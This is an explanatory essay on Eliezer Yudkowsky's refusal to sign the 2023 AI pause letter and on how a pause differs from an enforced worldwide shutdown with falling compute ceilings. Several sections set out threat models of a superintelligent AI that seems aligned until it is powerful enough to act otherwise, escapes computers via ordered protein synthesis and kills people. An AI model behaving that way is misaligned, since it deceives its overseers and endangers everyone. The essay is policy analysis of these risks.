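# Why Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 AI pause letter, and how a pause differs from a shutdown

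## The March 2023 letter and what it asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that writes text and computer code in reply to written requests. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including some of the best-known AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt backed by force. The pause never happened, and people were still arguing over the two demands in late 2026.

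A pause and a shutdown differ mainly in how they end. A pause halts some AI training for a set time or until people have finished some stated work. A shutdown halts large AI training indefinitely; the one Yudkowsky wants is worldwide, and states would enforce it. Either can have an exit condition, meaning something that must be true before anyone lifts the halt. Unlike a set date, which arrives whatever has happened in the meantime, an exit condition may never be met.

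### The setting in March 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. According to WIRED's report on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), GPT-4 scored highly on many academic tests but still made trivial logical mistakes and sometimes invented facts. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its models in the Bing search engine. Google had held back its own language models over ethical concerns until that year, when it rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) described the letter as a response to GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT, which had set off this race.

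A company makes a model like GPT-4 in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the text in its training data. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. OpenAI had not released the figure for GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments that followed the letter, reproduces an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took roughly eight times the compute of the next largest model and roughly seventy times that of GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled in 2020.

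Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, and nobody had built it in 2023. The gravest fear behind the demands for a pause and for a shutdown is that somebody will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. Tegmark, FLI's president, described its work in a statement to the US Senate as policy research, advocacy, grant-making and public education on powerful technologies. In 2017 FLI coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI, which are cited in the first paragraph of the 2023 letter.

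Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who in 2000 co-founded the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. MIRI spent most of its history on the theory of how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, but Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, did.

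### The text, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute letter is less than two pages long. Its premise is that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can endanger society, and it criticises laboratories for racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. It asks whether we should let machines flood the public with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation. It says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". These concerns range from propaganda, already a visible problem in 2023, to the end of human control, so people with quite different fears could sign the letter.

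The letter says developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". It adds that this confidence needs good grounds and must increase with the size of a system's possible effects. The letter also cites OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their compute grows. The letter agrees and says that point has come.

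The letter asked all AI labs to immediately pause only the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, for "at least 6 months". It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

Several of these terms were still undeveloped. On the day of release, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter neither defined a model's "power" nor gave a way to verify the pause. WIRED's reporter thought a government moratorium unlikely within six months. If that was right, the moratorium would have come too late to cover the proposed pause period.

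The letter asked labs and independent experts to use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Any system that follows the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the strict standard used for criminal convictions. The letter claims in a footnote that there is ample legal precedent, but the example it gives is much weaker. The AI Principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) require that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

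All work outside that one class of training run could continue. Labs could keep selling and improving GPT-4 and its rivals, and could train new models up to the same level. The drafters wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and they asked researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, aligned and trustworthy, among other things. The letter did not ask anyone to stop making chips or building data centres. Tegmark repeated in an interview six months later that the letter had only called for a pause on "these ever more gigantic models", so that policymaking could catch up (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*).

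The letter also asked developers to work in parallel with policymakers on a separate list of measures. These included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, and watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic. The list also covered auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause.

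The letter ends by proposing a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have. It argues that society has paused other dangerous technologies, and it lists human cloning, human germline modification (heritable changes to a person's genes), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. These examples include both pauses and shutdowns. National bans on cloning people generally have no end date, whereas the United States lifted its funding pause on gain-of-function research in 2017, after setting up a review process.

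### Drafting, dates and signatures

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal) and Stuart Russell (Berkeley), and with the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. Everyone else learned of it when FLI asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). Some people suspected that Elon Musk, who signed the letter and had helped found OpenAI before breaking with it, was trying to slow down a competitor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). But the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Reuters first called it the primary donor and later corrected the story.

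The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on Wednesday 29 March, so both dates appear in later accounts. FLI had circulated it under a press embargo, which meant reporters agreed to hold the story until a set time, but somebody shared it on social media too early. By the early hours of 29 March, Stein-Perlman (2023) had posted the full text, as *FLI open letter*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers take a strong interest in AI risk.

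WIRED initially quoted a draft of the letter that explicitly included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" in the pause. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final text omits the phrase. By OpenAI's account, then, complying would have meant not starting a GPT-5 training run, rather than interrupting one.

When the letter leaked early, FLI had no working check on signatures, and names at first went onto the page unconfirmed. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that before the embargo ended, the list showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates near the top. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared a second time, and so did the rapper Ja Rule's. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was also briefly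 on the list and publicly denied signing. FLI then stopped displaying new signatures, though it kept collecting them, and said it had verified the names at the top directly.

That decision probably explains most of the disagreement over how many people signed. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. On 31 March, Reuters counted more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave a figure of over 30,000. The reporters seem to have counted the names on display, and FLI the names it had received. Vetting would also explain the lower totals that followed, which were over 20,000 in FLI's April policy paper and 27,565 in a PDF of the letter from 5 May. The counter on FLI's web page for the letter later stood at 31,810. About 30,000 is a fair figure for the letter's eventual support, and the figures under 2,000 date from its first three days.

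### Six months, or until it is safe

The letter gives two answers about when training may resume. Its general rule is that developers may build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence in the results, a condition that could take one year or fifty to satisfy. Its specific request is for a pause of at least six months. The words "at least" loosely connect the two by making six months a minimum. But the letter does not say who should judge whether the labs have met the condition, or what should happen if six months pass with no protocols in place.

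In *FLI open letter*, a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant declined to sign because they did not believe that any audit or protocol could prove future systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They argued that if the pause went ahead and companies announced such protocols, signatories who then objected would look dishonest, because they had already endorsed the idea that six months was enough to find them. Another participant replied that the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so people could read it as support for an indefinite pause. The first participant accepted the correction but still did not sign, by then mainly because they distrusted governments.

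In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute described the request as a pause "for 6 months", omitting the letter's "at least". To the objection that other countries would catch up, it replied that six months was not long enough for that. This reply works for a halt with an end date but not for one that lasts until systems are demonstrably safe.

In the same FAQ, FLI explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It argued that most researchers regard the total compute in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. FLI did not propose a number. A threshold would give inspectors something to measure, although outsiders could only estimate how much compute GPT-4 had used. FLI conceded in its policy paper that better chips and algorithms will reduce the resources that training requires. As they do, a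 model stronger than GPT-4 could eventually fall below a threshold set at GPT-4's compute, which would hardly matter during a six-month pause but would matter a great deal over ten years.

FLI offered the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA as a precedent. It was held at the same Californian conference centre that gave the 2017 AI principles their name. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. According to FLI, researchers had halted such experiments over safety hazards, then leading scientists and government experts at the conference prohibited some of them and wrote rules for the rest, after which biotechnology made huge progress. In this account the pause worked, and it ended because there were rules, so the analogy supports pausing until a condition is met better than it supports pausing for a fixed number of months.

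FLI mainly hoped that the companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. It acknowledged that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said the pause could help direct political will towards them.

*Policymaking in the Pause*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 12 April and revised a week later, sets out those measures in seven recommendations for governments to adopt whether or not the labs stopped. The first is that independent auditors should certify general-purpose models and other high-risk systems before release. The United States then had only a voluntary framework, under which a company could accept the risks it created for everyone else. The second would require anyone wanting a large amount of compute to complete a risk assessment first. To make this enforceable, sellers of chips and cloud computing would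 check who their customers were, governments would monitor data centres, and software built into chips would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs.

FLI also wanted national AI agencies with enforcement powers, and strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. It asked governments to require hidden identifying marks in the models themselves, because one of Meta's had leaked online that March and the company could not identify the leaker. It also wanted more public money for safety research. Private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making it safe, by an estimate that FLI thought was probably too low. Finally, it recommended standards to help people recognise AI-generated content, and laws requiring that people be told when they are talking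 to a chatbot.

All seven rules are for an industry that continues to train large models. The rule on compute comes closest to a halt, but a lab that passed the required risk assessment could still train a model of any size. FLI did not propose a compute ceiling, a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use in one training run.

The paper's description of the pause is closer to the general rule than the FAQ's was. FLI wrote that it had called on labs to stop "until they have protocols in place" that ensure their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a condition without a time limit. The conclusion returns to the six months. FLI acknowledged there that governments might not manage all of the recommendations in that time, and argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while they began. In September, FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires,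 Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which counts the period from 22 March. By then FLI was treating its letter as a request for a six-month pause, since a pause that lasts until protocols exist has no expiry date.

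## Why Yudkowsky did not sign

From the start, Yudkowsky read the letter as a request for a six-month pause. He responded in TIME on 29 March 2023, the day the letter became public. He began by saying that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. But he "refrained from signing" because he thought the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little to solve it.

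These are two complaints, one about how the drafters described the danger and one about the size of the remedy. The article is a magazine column and does not lay out its argument in steps. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The danger comes from AI that is smarter than humans. The "human-competitive" AI that the letter discusses is not the key issue.
2. Nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing.
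3. If anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI by anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
4. There is no second try, because nobody would survive a failed first one.
5. Making such AI safe could take decades, and nobody has a plan that would work if only the world granted it six months.
6. People who hear about the danger for the first time deserve to know how bad it is, and nobody should tell them that a six-month moratorium will fix it.

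Therefore the letter understates the danger and asks for too little, and he will not sign it.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger and about the time needed, the letter does fall short, but someone who agrees with him might still reasonably sign it. To justify withholding a signature, he also needs his point about what the public deserves to hear and the unstated assumption that signing would help tell people that six months is enough.

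### The danger he had in mind

Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than people. In an interview the day after the article came out, he said that nobody, including him and the people who had signed, was claiming GPT-4 was about to kill anyone, and that GPT-5 would probably not end the world either. He wanted to stop well before AI became smarter than people because nobody knows exactly where that point is, and because a halt gets harder once companies have built a new model into everything.

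The article is best known for its claim that everyone will die. Companies do not write a model's goals into it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside a trained model what a much more capable system would try to do. Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle build an AI that cares about them, but that nobody currently knows how. An AI without that care could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. He compared the resulting conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He did not expect the AI to stay inside computers for long, because some laboratories will make proteins to order from DNA sequences emailed by customers.

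Yudkowsky had argued for these steps at length elsewhere, but the magazine article mostly gave his conclusions. Under a repost of the article on LessWrong, one commenter questioned his claim that AI capabilities were running vastly ahead of alignment. The commenter recalled an argument by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger that, if this were so, GPT-4 should be less aligned than GPT-3, but OpenAI reported that it was more aligned. Another commenter answered that a system can seem aligned until it is powerful enough to behave otherwise. That seems right, but it also means that good behaviour by GPT-4 could never have been strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which makes the view hard to test before systems become that powerful.

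In most engineering, people can build something, watch it fail and build a better one. Yudkowsky argued that this is impossible with superhuman AI because everyone who might have learned from the failure would be dead. He asked only for AI that does not kill literally everyone, not for perfect safety. He added that if people held AI to the standards they apply to a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, the entire field would have to shut down the next day. His argument holds only if the first serious failure comes from a system already too strong to stop. If weaker systems fail in similar ways first, researchers can learn from them. The claim that there is no second try therefore depends heavily on the claim that a laboratory could build such a system without noticing.

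He also denied that anyone had a plan. OpenAI openly intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he wrote that hearing this ought to make any sensible person panic. Presumably he meant that people would have to trust that AI before they knew how to make AI trustworthy. He wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all, but he offered no evidence.

One argument in the article does apply to the next model, GPT-5. Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness from its training data. But if GPT-5 was as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3, he thought people could no longer justifiably say it was probably not self-aware, because nobody would know. He saw this partly as a moral problem, since a conscious AI ought to have rights. He also thought that people who cannot tell whether they are creating a conscious mind do not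 know what they are doing and should stop. He presented this argument as an aside and said that the danger of extinction does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

### Thirty years against six months

Yudkowsky estimated the time needed with a single comparison. More than 60 years had passed between the first work on AI and the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". Half of 60 years is 30 years, so a six-month pause would cover one sixtieth of the time needed, or less, since both of his figures are minimums. If we count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, AI took 67 years to reach those capabilities. Half of that is 33.5 years, and six months is one sixty-seventh of it.

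This is a rough guess based on one example, the history of AI, and Yudkowsky does not explain why safety should take half as long as capabilities rather than a tenth or twice as long. Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort. So few people worked full-time on AI safety in 2023 that much more staff and funding might greatly shorten the work. On the other hand, AI researchers spent their 60 years on trial and error, which Yudkowsky thinks will not be possible for the step that matters most.

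His conclusion can hold even if the estimate is far off. If the work took three years instead of thirty, six months would still be only a sixth of the time needed. The important quantity is the shortfall, meaning the time that safety needs minus the time left before somebody builds a superintelligence. If safety needs 30 years and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in ten, the shortfall is 20 years and the pause covers one fortieth of it. A six-month pause would be enough only if the shortfall were six months or less, and Yudkowsky had no reason to expect that.

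A six-month halt to training would probably also delay AI progress by less than six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), expected it to have very little impact on the pace of progress. He pointed out that the laboratories could keep collecting data and improving their techniques, so OpenAI could train GPT-5 half a year late but with almost half a year of extra progress included. He still supported the idea of the pause, for reasons that had little to do with its direct effect.

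When Yudkowsky wrote that six months was too short, he meant too short to change attitudes as well as to do the research. His sentence "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months" follows a remark about Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who had said in February that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. The gap is between how seriously people were taking the problem and how seriously they had needed to take it for the past 30 years. The case for despair is weaker for attitudes than for research, because attitudes can change much faster than a science can mature. Yudkowsky also reported a hopeful sign. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can) might cause extinction, tended to say that maybe nobody should build it.

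### Better than nothing, but unsigned

Yudkowsky had said that the six-month moratorium would be better than no moratorium, so he would presumably have voted for it in a referendum. But signing an open letter also means endorsing its account of the problem.

Yudkowsky was not alone in wanting a pause but objecting to the text of the Future of Life Institute letter. In the LessWrong discussion of the letter, one participant wrote that you can support a policy without signing a flawed argument for it, and that making sure the usual arguments for it are good is itself a form of support. A participant who had declined to sign said they would have signed a narrower letter that simply argued for the pause.

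The letter's wording probably mattered more in his case than in most, because readers who knew his earlier warnings could have taken his signature as a sign that the letter described the danger as he saw it. He also had little hope that governments would act. In a note of 31 March he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his own proposals and that he expected everyone to die. He did not say in the article what chance he gave the letter's pause. But if he thought the pause was unlikely too, the letter's main effect would be on what people believed about AI, and a mild description of the danger would do more harm than a mild request.

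Yudkowsky wrote that he would back a plan for Earth to survive that needed only a six-month moratorium, but that no such plan existed. He did not consider a demand worthless just because it was incomplete, and he did not ask others to refuse to sign the letter.

The best evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI did not force him to refuse is that Nate Soares of MIRI signed while holding much the same view of the danger. According to Zvi, Soares signed because the letter was a step in the right direction, but he thought it did not go far enough and endorsed Yudkowsky's article more fully. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, also signed while saying that he did not agree with everything in the letter. Both men supported the policy and stated their disagreements with the letter separately.

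Yudkowsky could have done the same, and he had an unusually good place to publish the correction. Because a signature can mislead people, thinking the letter was "better than nothing" did not oblige him to sign, but he could have largely removed that risk. Refusing made his position clearer, because readers could learn in one sentence that the best-known pessimist about AI found the letter too weak to sign, without having to weigh a signature against a list of reservations. Both he and Soares made reasonable choices about how to communicate their views.

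### Whether he was fair to the letter

Yudkowsky's first sentence accurately quotes the letter's request for a pause of "at least" six months. After that, he refers to a six-month moratorium four times and never mentions again that six months was the minimum. The difference matters because the letter also sets a general rule that developers need good grounds for confidence before they build powerful systems. Yudkowsky believed nobody was close to meeting that standard, so if someone with his beliefs applied it strictly, it would stop training for decades. Zvi, who disliked the standard, thought it was close to a de facto ban.

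Yudkowsky read the letter much as its publishers soon did in their own FAQ. He could have read it as a call for a long halt, cautiously labeled, but it put nobody in charge of extending the six months. There is also a case against signing a letter whose strict reading most signatories would not accept. Zvi wrote that he would prefer people who want a full halt to say so, and that anyone who thinks GPT-5 threatens humanity should argue that openly instead of demanding proof that it will not take people's jobs. Yudkowsky takes a similar position when he insists on telling the public how bad things are.

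Yudkowsky is less fair about "human-competitive" intelligence. The letter does open with that phrase, but the Future of Life Institute also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace them. The first footnote lists Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The drafters had clearly thought about smarter-than-human AI. Still, they raised it as the third of four questions, after propaganda and jobs, and the word "extinction" never appears in the letter. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die, so he can fairly call that an understatement.

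The letter never claimed that a six-month moratorium would fix the problem, and it also called for new regulators and other lasting measures. Yudkowsky's warning applies better to the impression a casual reader would get from headlines about a six-month pause.

### A first step or a substitute

One commenter on the LessWrong repost of Yudkowsky's article asked whether a worse step that the world will take isn't preferable to a better one that it won't. The commenter added that the first step might make the next one easier, once people had seen that the first was not so bad.

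Zvi made the fuller case in 2023. He thought the pause mattered almost entirely as groundwork for later coordination. He argued that the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody believes anyone else will coordinate, so a small early success would make a larger one easier to imagine. He agreed with those who said to start now, even if it is too early, because waiting until it is no longer too early means starting too late. He also thought training was the right place to practise, because large training runs are slow and expensive and need specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model. He was impatient with people who would sign a letter only if it set out every future detail and they agreed with all of it, since such people can never coordinate.

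Yudkowsky had once used similar reasoning. In an earlier comment, which a later reviewer of the article quoted on LessWrong, he suggested that people who hoped to solve AI through policy should first try to ban gain-of-function research, an easier case where a win would give them valuable experience. He was partly teasing, because he expected them to fail and lose their optimism sooner. But if an easy win is good practice, a six-month pause would have been too. When the reviewer brought this up, he answered that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would remove the danger, and that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left."

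Some opponents of the letter also expected a short pause to be extended. In the LessWrong discussion, one predicted that after six months the same people would say they were still not convinced and ask for another six, and so on. Yudkowsky had reason to hope for such extensions.

The opposite worry is that a small request uses up the public's attention. People who believe a pause has dealt with the problem may be less willing to accept a shutdown afterwards, and if the six months pass without a disaster, those who asked for the pause may look foolish. Yudkowsky's remark about not telling people that a moratorium will fix things is mostly about the first danger. The pause never happened, so nobody could test whether that danger was real.

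Zvi, who never signed the letter, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that he had been wrong to welcome it. He thought it weakened a better statement that came out two months later, and that for years people used it to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if they had all wanted to pause in 2023. This is one well-informed observer's impression, and it supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. By Zvi's account, the letter mostly hurt people who wanted less than a pause, and a louder demand for a worldwide shutdown would be at least as easy to use against them.

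### If extinction is only fairly likely

Yudkowsky wrote as someone who expects extinction by default. Many people who take the danger seriously think extinction is far less likely, and under the same repost they argued about how much of his case would still hold if they were right.

One commenter compared AI to a flight, scoring a safe flight at 10 points and a fatal one at −1,000. If the chance of survival is *x*, the expected value is 10*x* − 1000(1 − *x*), which is zero when *x* is 1000/1010, or about 99%. By the same calculation, people should want to slow AI down unless they put the chance of extinction below about 1%. That threshold depends entirely on the ratio between the harm and the benefit, which the commenter chose for a flight. If extinction were only nine times as bad as successful AI is good, the break-even risk would be 10%, but few people would rate extinction so mildly.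 The calculation also leaves out that a delay mostly postpones the benefits rather than forfeiting them, which makes slowing down look better, and that enforcing a halt has drawbacks of its own.

In another exchange on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the LessWrong copy of the article, one commenter wrote that if the risk were about 1%, almost everyone would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals were deranged, and that if it were 50% or more, everyone would want to destroy the machines. Another replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million people. That is a good reason to spend a great deal on reducing a 1% risk, but it does not show that a shutdown backed by force is the right way to reduce it, since a war could also kill tens of millions.

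Soares has argued that the uncertainty itself is reason enough to stop. In July 2026 he criticised a new open letter by 1,224 employees of AI companies, which opened by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. In a reply that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Soares called the letter "softpedaling" and said that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. Soares had signed the 2023 letter, but he was now making Yudkowsky's complaint about understatement, with an argument that applies whether the risk is 2% or 90%.

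If the risk were, say, 10%, Yudkowsky's complaint that the pause was too short would mostly hold, but his complaint about how the letter described the danger would be much weaker. If alignment takes decades and a failure would be final, six months is too little whether the chance of failure is one in ten or nine in ten. At 10%, however, "Everyone will die" would be an overstatement, and the letter's references to profound risks and a possible loss of control would be a fair if rather gentle summary. Since he withheld his signature mainly because of how the letter described the danger to the public, his refusal is harder to defend at 10% than his view that the pause was too short.

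Uncertainty about how long the work will take also makes a short pause more valuable. Suppose alignment is equally likely to take any length of time up to 30 years. If the total time available is under 30 years, every six months of real delay raises the chance of finishing in time by one sixtieth, or about 1.7 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth more than 130 million lives on average. Six months looked trivial when the work was sure to take 30 years, but under this uncertainty even a few weeks of real delay would be worth millions of lives on average. Someone who sees the problem this way has a much stronger reason to sign anything that makes the pause a little more likely.

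## The shutdown he asked for instead

Yudkowsky used the rest of his TIME article to argue that governments would have to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Most of his other demands follow from the moratorium being indefinite. A halt with no end date gives competitors outside it all the time they need to catch up, so it has to cover every country. Enforcing it then requires tracking chips, limiting the size of training runs, and dealing with any government that refuses to take part.

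### What each part is for

Yudkowsky thought the AI industry was stuck in a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if they all stopped but nobody would gain by stopping alone. He wrote that many researchers expect a catastrophe but stay because they believe others will carry on if they quit. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in, so he addressed states rather than the labs.

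His proposal did not require every state to act at once. He wrote that if the policy started in the United States, China would have to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a technology that would kill people in both countries, not seeking an advantage. This is a good reason to refuse exceptions for governments and militaries, as he did. If the United States closed its companies' data centres while its army kept training large models, it would appear to be seeking an advantage.

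*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that states may keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. Even a state with nothing to hide has to prove that to its rivals, and a military exemption would make the proof nearly impossible because any hidden site could be an exempt one. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, one built by an army would kill everyone just as surely as one built by a company.

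The only exception he considered was for biology. With infinite freedom to write the laws, he might have allowed AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as nobody trained it on text from the internet or to the point where it started talking or planning. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would presumably qualify. But he would have dropped the exception immediately if it complicated things at all, and it probably would have. Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute by counting chips and hours. To enforce an exception, they would also need to know what data went into each run and what the model can do, and every lab would have a reason to describe its work as biology. Biology models can also be dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, researchers in 2022 used a drug-design model to design new biochemical weapons.

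Yudkowsky also wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most AI training, and a cluster is a large number of them wired together. If only large training runs were banned, anyone who kept a cluster could break the ban quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming an illustrative round figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the site could in principle do 10²⁵ operations in under five hours. That is around the scale of outside estimates for GPT-4's entire training. A real run would be less efficient, but inspectors who visited once a month could still miss it.

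Closing the clusters would be expensive because they also run finished models for customers. The letter's long "AI summer" depends on people continuing to use existing systems, but Yudkowsky did not mention what would happen to services like ChatGPT. Barnett would let existing models keep running on monitored chips. He treats switching the chips off as a last resort if governments do not trust the monitoring, because it would lose the models' economic benefits.

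Barnett also explains why a halt is much easier to enforce at the training stage, before a dangerous model exists, than afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, and anyone who has the model can copy it. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips in one place far more easily than they can find every small group of chips that might be running a copy.

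The demand to "track all GPUs sold" is meant to find undeclared clusters. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so governments could track each new chip from the start. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers have moved them across a border without records.

Yudkowsky wanted immediate multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the members to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The threat was meant to remove the advantage that countries would otherwise gain by not signing.

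### A ceiling that has to fall

Yudkowsky wanted governments to cap the compute used to train an AI model, and to lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. If the cap stayed at the amount used to train GPT-4, labs could legally train a better model every year.

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every *T* months. To hold ability steady, the ceiling must halve just as often. If it starts at *C*₀, then after *t* months it should be

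*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models, estimated *T* at about 8 months. At that rate, ten years contains 15 halvings, so the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

If the ceiling started at, say, 10²⁵ operations, a run of that size would keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for about a month at the round figure above. Ten years later the ceiling would be 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which one chip can do in about nine days, so inspectors would have to look for single computers instead of warehouses.

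Chips get cheaper as well. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for the same ten years, a run at the ceiling that cost $100 million at the start would cost less than $60 at the end. That growth might not continue if the world closed its large clusters, since chipmakers would lose their best customers.

Regulators would also have to guess *T*. Epoch AI's 2024 study gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which implies that the compute required would fall between about 380-fold and 17 million-fold over ten years. If the true figure is 5 months and regulators assume 8, they fall nine halvings behind in a decade. A lab training at the legal limit could then build a model that would have taken 512 times the original ceiling when the limit was first set.

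Most newer estimates show faster progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives efficiency gains of 2× to 6× per year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. Its author acknowledged that this guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60× per year by looking only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

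| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | *T* | Fall in the ceiling over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 33,000 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 12 to 4.6 months | 1,000 to 60 million times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 10 billion times |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 3 to 2 months | 1 trillion times or more |

MIRI's measure is probably the closest to what a regulator needs, because the danger comes from whoever can do the most with the least compute. But the last column becomes implausible at the faster rates. At ten times a year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would fall in ten years to 10¹⁵, or two and a half seconds on one chip. That is too little to train GPT-4, so progress must slow down at some point, though nobody knows when. A more useful measure is how long the ceiling takes to fall to one chip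 running for nine days. At ten times a year, this takes about four and a half years instead of ten.

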